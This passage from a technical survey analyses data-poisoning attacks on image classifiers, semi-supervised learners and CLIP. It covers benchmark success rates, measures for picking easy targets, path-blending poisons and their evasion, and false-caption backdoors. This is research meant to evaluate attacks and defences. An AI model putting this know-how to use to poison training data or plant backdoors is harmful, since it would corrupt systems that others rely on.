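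The success of the backdoor attacks depended strongly on the trigger. The hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate fell from 69% to 33% with a 5-by-5-pixel patch and to 20% with a 3-by-3 patch. The clean-label backdoor's success rate rose from 86% to 97% when its patch grew to 5 by 5 pixels, but fell to 2% when it used the hidden-trigger attack's patch image.

### Why the same poison fraction can mean different things

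Researchers often describe an attacker's resources by ρ alone. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether this is enough by holding ρ at 1% and enlarging the training set from 500 images to all 50,000 in CIFAR-10, keeping each attack's baseline conditions. These are some of the resulting success rates, in per cent:

| Poisons / training images | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
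|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 500 | 46 | 100 | 6 | 26 |
| 25 / 2,500 | 67 | 98 | 2 | 43 |
| 100 / 10,000 | 72 | 82 | 4 | 55 |
| 500 / 50,000 | 78 | 26 | 92 | 53 |

Convex Polytope looks more than twice as effective as feature collision with 500 training images, but only a third as effective with 50,000. Comparing one attack's result on a small dataset with the other's on a large one could therefore put either ahead, even though ρ was 1% in both tests. The clean-label backdoor hardly worked with 200 poisons or fewer, but its success rate rose to 30% with 300 and 92% with 500.

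The researchers repeated the test under the benchmark's conditions to check that the differences did not come from the attacks' separate baselines. Convex Polytope's success rate again fell, from 33% with 2,500 images to 4% with 50,000, while feature collision's fell only from 22% to 18%.

Schwarzschild and colleagues don't explain these trends. Extra poisons may add little to Convex Polytope because its search puts most of the weight on a few of them, while the growing number of clean images still keeps the target in its own class. In feature collision, each poison lies near the target on its own, so the effects of extra poisons should add up. Another of their tests fits this explanation. They raised the number of poisons from 25 to 250 while keeping the training set at 2,500 images and the extractor known to the attacker. Feature collision's success rate rose from 22% to 93%, while Convex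 Polytope's rose only from 33% to 49%. They call the gains from extra poisons "almost always small", which is clearly wrong for feature collision. But 250 poisons would be every image of their class in this training set, and few attackers could poison that many.

### The benchmark

The benchmark combines the stricter conditions that Schwarzschild and colleagues had tried separately. Every poison must stay within ε = 8 of its base image, and victims train with SGD, normalisation and augmentation. Every attack uses the same fixed, randomly chosen targets and base images. In transfer learning, the victim freezes a feature extractor pretrained on other classes. The attacker receives the weights of one network. Backdoor attacks may use any 5-by-5-pixel patch.

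For a frozen extractor, the table shows the success rate against the attacker's own extractor, followed by the average for two extractors she has not seen. For CIFAR-10 training from scratch, it shows results for ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 (a compact network for phones) and VGG11, in that order. All rates are in per cent.

| | CIFAR-10, frozen extractor | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, frozen extractor | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
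|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 2,500 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Poisons (ρ) | 25 (1%) | 500 (1%) | 250 (0.5%) | 250 (0.25%) |
| Attacker's network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | VGG16 | VGG16 |
| Other victims | VGG11, MobileNetV2 | VGG11, MobileNetV2 | ResNet-34, MobileNetV2 | none |
| Trials per victim | 100 | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| Feature collision | 22 / 7 | 0 / 1 / 3 | 49 / 2 | 4 |
| Convex Polytope | 33 / 7 | 0 / 1 / 1 | 14 / 1 | 0 |
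| Bullseye Polytope | 85 / 8.5 | 3 / 3 / 1 | 100 / 10.5 | 44 |
| Gradient matching | – | 45 / 25 / 8 | – | 32 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5 / 6.5 | 0 / 1 / 2 | 3 / 1 | 0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 / 9.5 | 0 / 4 / 1 | 3 / 0.5 | 0 |

Some figures are uncertain because the published versions differ. The paper's appendix gives lower rates than its main text for several attacks on frozen CIFAR-10 extractors, including 16% instead of 22% for feature collision and 2% instead of 10% for the hidden-trigger backdoor. The project page kept by Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues lists feature collision at 32% against unseen TinyImageNet extractors, but both tables in the paper give 2%. Bullseye Polytope's rates are the same in the main text, the appendix and the project page.

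Bullseye Polytope is by far the strongest attack on a known extractor, but it rarely works on unknown ones. Aghakhani and colleagues tested the published poisons on more networks. Bullseye Polytope succeeded only 10% of the time against a ResNet-18 with different weights, compared with 6–9% against four other architectures. The attacker therefore gains little from knowing the architecture unless she also has the exact weights. She may well have them, because many victims use a popular extractor that anyone can download.

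A rate of 7% or 8% also includes some errors that would have happened without any poison. After transfer learning on 2,500 images, a clean ResNet-18 misclassifies about 20% of test images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, a random target would receive the adversarial label about 2% of the time. The benchmark has no control runs on clean data to measure the actual rate.

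When networks are trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, only gradient matching clearly works. Its success rate averages 26% over the three victim networks, one of which shares the attacker's architecture, and 16.5% over the other two.

The ranking is different on TinyImageNet, where Bullseye Polytope has a success rate of 44% and gradient matching 32%. Bullseye Polytope was not designed for training from scratch, and it almost never worked in that setting on CIFAR-10. The poison fraction is smaller on TinyImageNet, but each class has only 500 training images, so 250 poisons make up half of a class, while the 500 poisons on CIFAR-10 make up a tenth. This may explain part of Bullseye Polytope's success, and is another reason not to compare tests by ρ alone.

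### How precise the rates are

If the true success rate is p and the N trials are independent, the measured rate will typically miss it by about one standard error:

> SE = √(p(1 − p)/N)

The true rate is unknown, so researchers use the measured rate instead. Gradient matching's 45% in 100 trials gives a standard error of √(0.45 × 0.55/100) = 0.050, or 5 percentage points. A 60% rate in 30 trials, as in the original tests of feature collision, gives √(0.60 × 0.40/30) = 0.089, or about 9 points. A range of two standard errors on either side of the measured rate contains the true rate about 95% of the time. That range is 35% to 55% for gradient matching and 42% to 78% for feature collision.

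The standard error of the difference between two independent rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Gradient matching's success rates of 45% on ResNet-18 and 25% on MobileNetV2 have standard errors of 5.0 and 4.3 points, so their difference of 20 points has a standard error of 6.6. The difference is about three times its standard error and is unlikely to be chance. On TinyImageNet, with 25 trials each, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 11 times and gradient matching 8 times. Aghakhani and colleagues present this lead of 12 points as a win for their attack, but it is smaller than its standard error of nearly 14 points.

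The formula fails near 0% and 100%. It gives an attack that never succeeds in 100 trials a standard error of zero, as if its true rate were known exactly. When there are fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures, Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore set p to ½, which gives the largest possible standard error, 5 percentage points for 100 trials. This is cautious, because 0 successes in 100 trials makes true rates much above 3% unlikely. An attack with a true rate of 3% would fail all 100 trials about 5% of the time.

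Trials also have to be independent. Training eight victims on the same set of poisons, as in *Witches' Brew*, gives less information than eight trials with different targets, because an attack on an easy target may succeed all eight times. With ten targets, a 90% success rate would have a standard error of 9.5 points if success depended entirely on the target, twice the 4.7 points that *Witches' Brew* reports.

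Halving the standard error requires four times as many trials. Yang and colleagues needed 78 minutes to train one victim from scratch for 200 epochs, so 100 trials would take 130 hours on one such machine. Training on TinyImageNet takes longer, so the benchmark requires only 25 trials there.

### Later scores and the benchmark's limits

In June 2026, the project page still listed only the six original attacks. Anyone who submits a new attack must publish all the poisoned datasets, so that others can check the score without remaking the poisons. Other studies have used the benchmark's poisoned datasets and rules, mostly to test defences. Their results for undefended victims serve as repeat measurements.

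In 2022, Yang and colleagues trained new ResNet-18 victims on the 100 published gradient-matching datasets and got the same success rate, 45%. They also tested Bullseye Polytope on the benchmark's 100 cases with a known extractor, and it succeeded in 86, against 85 originally. When the victims trained for 40 epochs instead of 200, gradient matching's success rate fell to 25%. *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (2023), however, reported slightly lower success after 160 epochs than after 40. The effect of longer training may therefore depend on other settings, and test results should be reported with the number of epochs.

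The pixel bound probably explains much of the gap between the benchmark's 45% and the 90% that *Witches' Brew* reports for ResNet-18 at ε = 16. In Yang and colleagues' tests with 40 epochs, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time at ε = 16 and 25% of the time at ε = 8. But *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024), which used 100 randomly chosen targets as the benchmark did, found lower rates at ε = 16. Gradient matching succeeded 65% of the time when the attacker knew the architecture and 33.5% when the attacker did not. Bullseye Polytope succeeded every time against a known extractor, but even with the pixel bound doubled, the targeted attacks succeeded only 3–10% of the time against unknown ones.

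A better choice of surrogate networks might raise success against unknown extractors. The benchmark gives the attacker the weights of one network, and its main scores for the polytope attacks come from poisons made on that network alone. In a separate test, Schwarzschild and colleagues made poisons on several architectures at once. With 50 poisons among the 2,500 images, success against the unseen extractors rose from 7% to 19.5% for feature collision and from 8% to 22% for Convex Polytope. With 250 poisons, it rose from 17% to 69% for feature collision and from 5% to 37% for Convex Polytope. If the ensemble included the victims' architectures, part of this gain would not carry over to unfamiliar networks. Even so, the low scores against unknown extractors are partly due to making the poisons on only one network. The researchers did not test Bullseye Polytope, the strongest attack on known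 extractors, with an ensemble.

All the victims are convolutional networks, which process an image in small overlapping patches, and the images are small. Schwarzschild and colleagues used few networks so that researchers with modest computers could run the benchmark. It does not include MetaPoison, and it gives no transfer learning score for gradient matching because the attack's inventors had not tested it in that setting. Han and colleagues still used three of the benchmark's six attacks in 2026.

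## Why some targets are easy to poison and others are not

The benchmark attacks each target once, so its success rates don't show how much the outcome depends on the target. Xu and colleagues (first published in 2025, revised in September 2026) measured this by repeating each attack. For each of the first 100 airplanes in CIFAR-10's test set, they tried to make the network predict each of the nine wrong labels, using gradient matching with ρ = 1%. They trained eight networks from scratch for each of these 900 attacks.

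Overall, 78.94% of the trials succeeded, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded in all eight trials and 17.44% succeeded in three or fewer. Randomness in training can't explain this spread. If every trial had the same 78.94% chance of success, only about 15% of the attacks would succeed in all eight trials, and about 1% would succeed in three or fewer. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the target and the adversarial label.

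Huang and colleagues had found something similar with MetaPoison in 2020. They used poisoned frog images to attack each of 20 airplane images, and success was "highly variable" from one airplane to the next. (Their text gives 20 training runs per airplane, but the plot's caption gives 12.) They concluded that the particular target image matters more than the pair of classes.

They also tested every pair of CIFAR-10 classes, using a tenth of the training set and ρ = 10%. Trucks were the hardest targets and frogs the easiest. Each pair's rate came from only five targets with two training runs each, so a few easy images could make a whole pair look easy. The ranking also differs between attacks. In Xu and colleagues' tests of gradient matching, attacks on airplanes succeeded less often than attacks on trucks.

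### Predicting success from clean training

Shafahi and colleagues had found signs that outlying images are easier targets. Xu and colleagues start from a related idea, that an image whose predicted label keeps changing during clean training lies near a boundary, where a few poisons can push it across. To measure this, they train M networks on clean data from different random weights and record the label each one gives the target after each of N epochs. The *ergodic prediction accuracy* (EPA) is the share of correct labels:

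> EPA = number of correct predictions / (M × N)

The CIFAR-10 experiment used 100 networks and 40 epochs, which gives 4,000 predictions per target. The paper reports the EPA and the success rate for three pictures of cars, and the counts in this table are calculated from those figures. The 72 trials consist of eight training runs for each of nine adversarial labels.

| Target | Correct predictions | EPA | Successful trials | Success rate |
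|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-EPA car | 3,995 of 4,000 | 0.9988 | 16 of 72 | 22.22% |
| Medium-EPA car | 2,710 of 4,000 | 0.6775 | 65 of 72 | 90.28% |
| Low-EPA car | 110 of 4,000 | 0.0275 | 71 of 72 | 98.61% |

EPA requires the target's true label, which the victim may not have. The *dominant prediction score* (DPS) instead uses the label the networks give most often. For the high-EPA and medium-EPA cars, that label is "car", so DPS equals EPA. If the networks labelled the low-EPA car a truck 3,000 times, its DPS would be 0.75, which wrongly suggests that it is harder to poison than the medium-EPA car. This problem is rare among images with a high DPS. The most frequent label is correct for 99.55% of the 2,000 test images with the highest scores, but for only about 46% of the 2,000 with the lowest.

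In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues picked the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest from each CIFAR-10 class. They attacked all 1,000 images with every adversarial label, for 72,000 trials in total. Among airplanes, the success rate was 93.83% for the low-EPA images and 47.28% for the high-EPA images.

The effect of EPA is unusually clear for airplanes. For cats, even the least successful adversarial label worked 92% of the time across the two groups. It must therefore have worked at least 84% of the time on high-EPA cats, so EPA can't have made much difference for them.

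The 93.83% also includes errors that poisoning didn't cause. Each class has 1,000 test images, so a network with 95% accuracy misclassifies about 50 of them, and the 50 with the lowest EPA are largely the same images. Clean networks already produced 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of target and adversarial label. Xu and colleagues removed these when they compared adversarial labels, but they don't mention doing so for the 93.83%.

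A smaller test avoids this problem. Xu and colleagues chose airplane images with a somewhat lower EPA, 0.92 on average, that the clean network still classified correctly with over 98% confidence at the end of training. Attacks that tried to get these images classified as birds succeeded 90.5% of the time, compared with 46.8% for airplane images with an average EPA of 0.996. The network's final confidence averaged above 99.8% in both groups, so it would not have predicted the difference in success rates.

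EPA is much less informative about ordinary targets than about extreme ones. Across 200 randomly chosen airplanes, its correlation with gradient matching's success was −0.144, so it accounts for about 2% of the variation. The correlation for DPS was −0.095, which could be chance with 200 targets. For Bullseye Polytope, the correlations were stronger, at −0.511 for EPA and −0.390 for DPS. The weak correlations may be partly due to success seeming to fall steeply only when EPA is very close to 1, since a correlation measures how well a straight line fits.

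### Other attacks, networks and datasets

The next table gives success rates in per cent for targets with high, middle and low EPA. Two figures in a cell are for two different adversarial labels.

| Attack and victim | High EPA | Middle EPA | Low EPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, CIFAR-10, frozen extractor | 1.2 | – | 28.4 |
| Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10, frozen extractor | 49.8 | – | 94.7 |
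| Gradient matching, CIFAR-10, VGG-13 from scratch | 9.4 / 21.9 | 96.9 / 78.1 | 100 / 100 |
| Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10, VGG-13 from scratch | 0 / 0 | 3.1 / 0 | 68.8 / 65.6 |
| Gradient matching, TinyImageNet, VGG-16 from scratch | 65.6 / 78.1 | 84.4 / 93.8 | 25.0 / 53.1 |
| Bullseye Polytope, TinyImageNet, VGG-16 from scratch | 71.9 / 59.4 | 62.5 / 68.8 | 34.4 / 75.0 |

The results for frozen extractors are the most convincing, because Xu and colleagues used only targets that every clean network classified correctly at the end of training. On TinyImageNet, by contrast, the low-EPA targets were the hardest to poison in three of the four comparisons. They attribute this to underfitting, since each class has only 500 training images and predictions fluctuate widely. The number of classes may also matter, because with 200 classes, an image that is hard to classify may still look nothing like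 the class the attacker has chosen.

The number of poisons also matters. Xu and colleagues found dogs easy to attack at ρ = 1%, with success rates of 96.3% for high-EPA targets and 98.8% for low-EPA targets, but at ρ = 0.1% the rates were 26.3% and 66.2%. In another test, on ten high-EPA images, raising ρ from 1% to 5% increased success only from 63.8% to 72.5%. Xu and colleagues conclude that difficulty is largely a property of the target. But they raised ρ for only one attack, and a different attack might make better use of the extra poisons.

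Xu and colleagues also studied an attack on image generators in which a disguised picture teaches the generator the style of a copyrighted one. The attack became less effective as they blurred the picture used for the disguise, and it failed when they chose a copyrighted picture with a simpler layout. They judged these few examples by eye and didn't calculate EPA or any other predictor, so the test shows only that success depends on the pictures.

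### The smallest step that changes the label

EPA gives each target a single number, but success also depends on the adversarial label. Among the 100 ships in the main experiment, the average success rate was 67% for the hardest label and 93% for the easiest. Xu and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, which they call the poisoning distance, δ. It is the smallest single training step on the mislabelled target that makes a clean network give it the adversarial label:

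> δ = min{η > 0 : f(x_t; θ − η∇L_adv(θ)) = y_adv}

Here f is the label the network predicts, and θ are its weights after clean training. We can find δ by binary search over the step size.

The two-weight classifier used earlier to explain gradient matching is simple enough to do this by hand. Its weights are (1, −1), and the target is a bird at (1, 2) with a score of −1, where a positive score means "dog". With the label "dog", the target's gradient is (−0.73, −1.46). A step of size η changes the weights to (1 + 0.73η, −1 + 1.46η), and the bird's score to

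> (1 + 0.73η) + 2(−1 + 1.46η) = −1 + 3.66η

The score reaches zero at η = 0.27, so δ is about 0.27. For a bird at (0, 2), which has a score of −2, the same calculation gives 0.57, which suggests a harder target. The value δ is a step size, not a distance, because the distance the weights move also depends on the length of the gradient.

To test δ, Xu and colleagues compared the adversarial labels with the highest and lowest success rates in each class. The harder label had the larger average δ in eight of the ten classes, all but cats and horses. Guessing would do at least that well about 5% of the time. The averages were also close together. For airplanes, they were 0.119 for the harder label and 0.105 for the easier one, with standard deviations of 0.042 and 0.030, so δ is of little use for predicting how hard a single airplane is to poison.

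Even so, among targets that all had high EPA or all had low EPA, δ separated easy attacks from hard ones better than EPA did. It also takes much less computation, since calculating δ for all nine labels took 1.3 seconds with one trained network, while EPA requires training many networks.

### A lower bound on the number of poisons

The last of the four measures comes from Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. They asked how many poisons an attacker needs to make training end at a particular set of weights, θ_p. Let q be the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples, so that ρ = q/(1 + q). Training can settle at θ_p only if the average gradients of the clean data and the poisons cancel there:

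> g_clean + q · g_poison = 0

For a linear classifier with two classes, multiply both sides by θ_p. An example with margin m, its score counted as positive when the label is right, then contributes −m/(1 + eᵐ). This quantity can be as large as one likes for badly misclassified examples, but it never falls below −0.278. If the clean data contribute a positive amount, each poison can cancel only 0.278 of it, and therefore

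> q ≥ τ = max(θ_p · g_clean / 0.278, 0)

With c classes, the 0.278 becomes W((c − 1)/e), where W(z) is the number w for which weʷ = z. For ten classes it is about 1.10. If the clean data contribute 0.01 on average, τ is then about 0.9%, or roughly 450 poisons for 50,000 clean images. The same argument applies to the last layer of a neural network, but there the condition is necessary and may not be sufficient, so an attacker with more poisons than τ requires could still fail to reach θ_p.

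Xu and colleagues take θ_p to be the weights after the step that defines δ. They print the divisor as W(c − 1/e), which would make τ about a third too low for ten classes but would not change the ranking of targets. Their average values of τ range from 0.04% to 0.34%, or about 20 to 170 poisons, well below the 500 they used. Like δ, τ was higher for the harder label in eight of the ten classes, but this time the exceptions were dogs and horses.

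Xu and colleagues call τ a lower bound on the number of poisons needed for a given target, but it applies only to one set of weights, and many others would misclassify the same target. A correctly classified clean example has a positive margin and contributes a negative amount, so τ is zero for any weights that fit all the clean data. A network large enough to memorise a mislabelled copy of the target can fit all the clean data and still misclassify the target, in which case the bound is zero and uninformative.

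The attacker also doesn't have to reach θ_p exactly. Lu and colleagues tried to reproduce weights that lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21.69 percentage points. By the two-class formula, which they found more informative in practice, reaching those weights exactly required 1.29 poisons for every clean image. With only 0.03 poisons per clean image, their attack lowered accuracy by 13.73 points. The ten-class formula would give a threshold of about 0.33, still far more than they used. A victim can't treat τ as a certificate, although it may help to rank targets.

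### Why the average is so far above the benchmark's

In their first experiment, Xu and colleagues found an average success rate three times the benchmark rate that Schwarzschild and colleagues measured for the same attack at the same ρ.

| | Xu and colleagues | Schwarzschild and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 100 airplanes, all nine wrong labels | 100 random targets and labels |
| Victim | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and VGG11 |
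| Architecture known to attacker | always | for ResNet-18 only |
| Training | 40 epochs | 200 epochs |
| Pixel bound ε | not stated | 8 |
| Success rate | 78.94% | 26% (45% on ResNet-18) |

The attacker's knowledge explains part of the gap. When the victim is also a ResNet-18, the benchmark rate is 45%, which leaves 34 percentage points unexplained.

The choice of targets probably makes the gap larger, because airplanes were the hardest class in Xu and colleagues' tests. Images that clean networks already misclassify add little to the success rate. If the 100 airplanes included five to ten such images, each would give an automatic success for about one of the nine labels, and together these would make up roughly 1% of all the attacks. Judging by Yang and colleagues' tests, shorter training doesn't help the attacker either.

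The most likely explanation is the pixel bound. Xu and colleagues used the code released with *Witches' Brew*, whose main CIFAR-10 experiments on ResNet-18 allowed ε = 16. The 78.94% success rate on a difficult class is much closer to the 90% that Yang and colleagues measured at ε = 16 after 40 epochs than to the 25% they measured at ε = 8. The TinyImageNet results also support this explanation, since gradient matching succeeded 25–94% of the time with 50 poisons, while the benchmark rate with 250 poisons was 32%.

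If this is right, the two averages don't conflict, but the finding that 58.67% of attacks always succeeded may apply only at the larger bound. Nobody has repeated the eight-trial experiment at ε = 8, so it is unknown how the benchmark's 45% divides between easy and hard targets.

### Whether the hardest targets are the right measure

Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should report success on the targets that are hardest to poison, because security depends on the worst case. This is a good way to compare attacks, since almost any attack may succeed on easy targets. It is also the right measure for an attacker who can't choose her target, such as the retailer who wants to block one competitor's email. If that email is a hard target, the average success rate over random emails overstates her chances.

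But a victim's worst case is an attacker who picks an easy target. Suppose one attacker owns the three cars in the first table and wants a camera to misidentify any one of them. The success rate is 70% on average and 22% for the hardest car, but she would choose the car with a rate of 98.61%. Reporting only the hardest targets would make the system look far safer against her than it is. *Witches' Brew* describes an attacker who wants a luggage scanner to classify a particular bag as safe. That attacker could also photograph several bags and pick the most vulnerable.

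An attacker's best choices would be images like the airplanes with an EPA of around 0.92, which clean networks classify correctly and confidently at the end of training but which poisoning still caused to change label in about 90% of trials. Clean networks already misclassify many of the images with the lowest EPA, so she would gain little by poisoning those. To find the best targets, she would need training data similar to the victim's. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures could help attackers do this, but they consider the added risk limited because an attacker could already find easy targets by trying many attacks.

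They suggest that defenders rank inputs by EPA and give the lowest-ranked ones, which are the easiest to poison, extra protection such as manual inspection. This requires having the inputs in advance, which is unrealistic for a spam filter or a luggage scanner. The measure δ needs only the input and a trained network, so a defender could calculate it when the input arrives. However, all four measures assume a network trained on clean data, and a defender who can't tell which training examples are poisoned may not have one.

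## Semi-supervised, image-text and image-generating models

Nearly all the attacks described so far were clean-label attacks on hand-labelled images. Many models now learn from images that nobody has labelled by hand. An attacker can then put the target itself into the training set, where it gets a false label from the training method or from a caption. These attacks are therefore more like adding a mislabelled copy of the target than like a clean-label attack.

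### A path of unlabelled images

In *semi-supervised learning*, the victim has labels for only a few images. Researchers who test it on CIFAR-10 typically keep 40 or 250 of the 50,000 labels. The network predicts a label for each unlabelled image, and training treats the prediction as a real label once its probability is high enough. One method, UDA, sets the threshold at 0.95.

Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, attacked such victims by adding unlabelled images only. The attacker picks a labelled image x_s of class y_adv and blends it step by step into the target:

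> x_a = (1 − a)·x_s + a·x_t

At a = 0 the blend is x_s, and at a = 1 it is the unaltered target. With 50 evenly spaced blends, a pixel with value 100 in x_s and 200 in the target rises by about 2 with each blend. The network first learns x_s from its real label. It then gives the nearest blend the same label, because networks usually label very similar images alike. Once it predicts that label with high confidence, it trains on the prediction, which makes the next blend more likely to get the same label, and so on. In one run that Carlini plotted, the network had learned x_s after ten epochs and gave the target the same label at around epoch 80.

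When Carlini placed too few blends near the target, the label spread only to about a = 0.9 and did not reach the target. The best of eleven spacings put three times as many blends near x_s as near the target. It succeeded in seven of eight trials, against four of eight for even spacing, but this probably overstates its advantage because it was chosen as the best of eleven after so few trials.

The next table gives the combined successes on CIFAR-10, SVHN (about 600,000 pictures of house numbers) and STL-10, which has 100,000 unlabelled images. Carlini did not test UDA on STL-10. ρ is the share of the unlabelled images that are poisoned.

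| Training method | ρ = 0.1% | ρ = 0.2% | ρ = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 20 of 24 | 23 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| UDA | 10 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| MixMatch | 13 of 24 | 17 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| All | 67% | 81% | 91% |

At ρ = 0.1%, the attacker adds about 50 images to CIFAR-10, but she has to know one of the labelled images. If she doesn't know one, she can start from an unlabelled image of the intended class and connect it to several others. At ρ = 1%, this gave the target the intended label only 50% of the time, though the target got some wrong label every time.

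Carlini also trained 1,600 networks with FixMatch, one for each pairing of 40 starting images with 40 targets. To save time, he halved the unlabelled data and cut the training to a quarter of the epochs, and success fell to 51%. Attacks worked 85% of the time when they aimed for "bird" or "cat", but 25% when they aimed for "horse". As in the later tests of gradient matching, some targets almost never changed label and others nearly always did. The starting image also affected success, and Carlini found no explanation for either pattern.

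### Why more accurate methods were easier to poison

Carlini compared seven training methods on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels and ρ = 0.2%. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against the three in the table, which were the most accurate available. It rarely succeeded against the four older methods, whose accuracy reached only about 60%. He attributes the difference to better methods getting more out of the unlabelled data by passing labels between similar images. The attack uses the same process, so he expects further progress in training methods to make the problem worse.

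The older methods differ from the newer ones in many ways besides accuracy. Carlini therefore trained the three newer methods with a smaller network and fewer steps, which lowered their accuracy to 70–80%, and found that attack success still tracked accuracy. This is weaker support than it seems, because the label needs time to spread along the path, so a short training run could stop the attack whatever the accuracy. The drop to 51% in the 1,600 shortened runs also suggests this. The objection doesn't apply to the older methods, which were trained to their best accuracy, though Carlini concedes that he may have tuned the attack to the newer ones.

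The finding also applies to comparisons between training methods, and doesn't mean that a more accurate network is always easier to poison. Extra labels raise accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 the attack's success against MixMatch fell from five of eight trials with 40 labels to one of eight with 4,000. Against FixMatch, the attack succeeded in seven of eight trials at every label count tested.

The path makes the poisons easy to find for anyone who looks for it. Blended images lie on a straight line in pixel space, and Carlini's search found them in under ten minutes. An attacker can avoid the straight line by using an image generator to make the intermediate images, which worked in nine of ten trials at ρ = 1%. But each poison's predicted label still changes just after its neighbour's does, and Carlini separated the poisons from the clean images in every task he tried by tracking these changes.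 The victim has to train twice to use this check, and Carlini expects later attacks to evade it.

### False captions for a single image

Image-text models learn from pictures and the captions that accompany them on the web. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. It consists of an image network f and a text network g, which both output a list of numbers of the same length, called an *embedding*. Training makes the embeddings of a picture and its own caption similar, and those of mismatched pairs dissimilar. For picture i in a batch of n pairs, with s_ij as the similarity between picture i and caption j, the loss is

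> −log( exp(s_ii / T) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / T) )

where T is a positive number that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between captions. A second term does the same for each caption. The trained model can sort pictures into classes it was never explicitly taught, which researchers call *zero-shot* classification. It compares a picture's embedding with those of descriptions such as "a photo of a basketball" and picks the closest.

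Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, added copies of the target with captions that describe something else. To have a picture classified as a basketball, the attacker pairs it with captions from the dataset that contain the word "basketball". If there are P such captions, c_1 to c_P, training tries to increase

> ⟨f(x_t), g(c_1)⟩ + … + ⟨f(x_t), g(c_P)⟩ = P · ⟨f(x_t), ḡ⟩

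where ḡ is the average embedding of the captions and the brackets denote the similarity. The target's embedding moves towards that average, which should lie close to the embedding of "a photo of a basketball".

However, training can also raise the similarity by moving the captions towards the picture, which leaves the picture's classification unchanged. This cannot happen in a supervised network, because its labels are fixed. Carlini and Terzis therefore used varied captions. Moving one picture is easier than moving many different sentences, most of which contain words that also describe other pictures.

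Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models on Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3 million captioned pictures. With three poisons (ρ = 0.0001%), the models gave the target the adversarial label, one of 1,000 possible classes, 40% of the time. On a collection of 15 million pairs, the same share, 15 poisons, succeeded 20% of the time. They conclude that the larger collection isn't much harder to poison. With 32 models each, the two rates have standard errors of about 9 and 7 percentage points, so the difference could be chance. If it is real, a constant share of poisons becomes less effective as the collection grows, even though the number of poisons rises.

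The error persisted when a victim trained a new linear classifier on features from the poisoned image network. The attacker needs no access to that later training. Accuracy on other pictures did not fall measurably.

Carlini and Terzis also planted a backdoor using false captions, with a 16-by-16-pixel patch as the trigger. The attack reached a success rate of 50% with 300 poisons among 3 million pairs (ρ = 0.01%), a hundred times as many poisons as the single-target attack used. A backdoor has to work on pictures the model has never seen, whereas the single-target attack only requires the model to memorise one.

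Their tests of dataset and model size cover only the backdoor, and mostly measure how similar the embeddings of patched pictures become rather than how often the label changes. With 300 poisoned examples, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the training set had 50,000 pairs or 3 million. With 75, it weakened once the set exceeded a million pairs. The attack never worked on a model with 1 million weights, sometimes worked with 5 million and always worked with 30 million. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), an overview, argues that such backdoors are dangerous because they affect the embeddings, not just the boundaries between classes.

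### Larger datasets and later attacks

Carlini and Terzis assumed that the attacker could write any caption. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) dropped this assumption and used a much larger dataset, LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million web pictures with their captions. Its attacker can replace pictures, for instance by buying expired web domains, but has to use the listed captions. The researchers simulated this on their own copy of the data and trained one OpenCLIP model, an open version of CLIP. With 1,000 poisoned pictures, or 0.00025% of the data, the attack succeeded 60% of the time.

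The test used ten adversarial labels and one trained model. If each label had one target, the 60% success rate means six successes, with a standard error of about 15 points. The test is still important because it shows that the attack still works on a dataset more than a hundred times the size of Conceptual Captions. But it used over 300 times as many poisons as the three that gave 40% success, so the number needed may not have stayed constant.

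Researchers still study this attack in much the same form. The defence in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) assumes an attacker who can add false image-caption pairs but cannot interfere with training. Earlier attackers mostly copied their captions or filled them in from templates, but in *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) generated captions specifically to poison CLIP. The highest success rates they report are 95.83% for targeted poisoning and 98.68% for a backdoor, despite three defences designed for CLIP. The targeted poisoning figure may come from a small number of trials, since 23 successes in 24 attempts would give 95.83%.

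### Why so few poisons are enough

Carlini and Terzis contrast their poisoning rate of 0.0001% with the 1% common in clean-label attacks on supervised networks. Most of that ten-thousandfold gap comes from differences in what the attacker may do and in dataset size.

An attacker who uses false captions puts the target image itself in the training data. The data contain no correctly captioned copy of it, so the model can memorise the false pairs as it would a mislabelled copy. In a clean-label attack, the target is absent from the training data, and many correctly labelled pictures of its class counteract the poisons. Carlini and Terzis trained for 30 epochs in batches of 1,024, so three poisons appeared 90 times in total, in at most 90 of about 88,000 training steps.

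Dataset size accounts for much of the rest. Three poisons in CIFAR-10 would make ρ = 0.006%, sixty times the share in Conceptual Captions. A setting of 1% was customary, but gradient matching and MetaPoison sometimes succeeded with far smaller shares.

A fair comparison would add mislabelled copies of the target to a supervised dataset of several million images. Neither study did this, although Carlini assumes that a network able to memorise its training data would learn such a label. The attacks on image-text models may work because nobody compares the pictures with the captions in the training data, rather than because these models are unusually easy to fool. Checking hundreds of millions of pairs by hand would remove the reason for using such data.

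Semi-supervised learning is an intermediate case. The attacker can add the target image to the training data but can't label it, so she needs dozens more images to get the model to give it the label she wants. This is consistent with the much larger share of the data, about 0.1%, that Carlini needed to poison.

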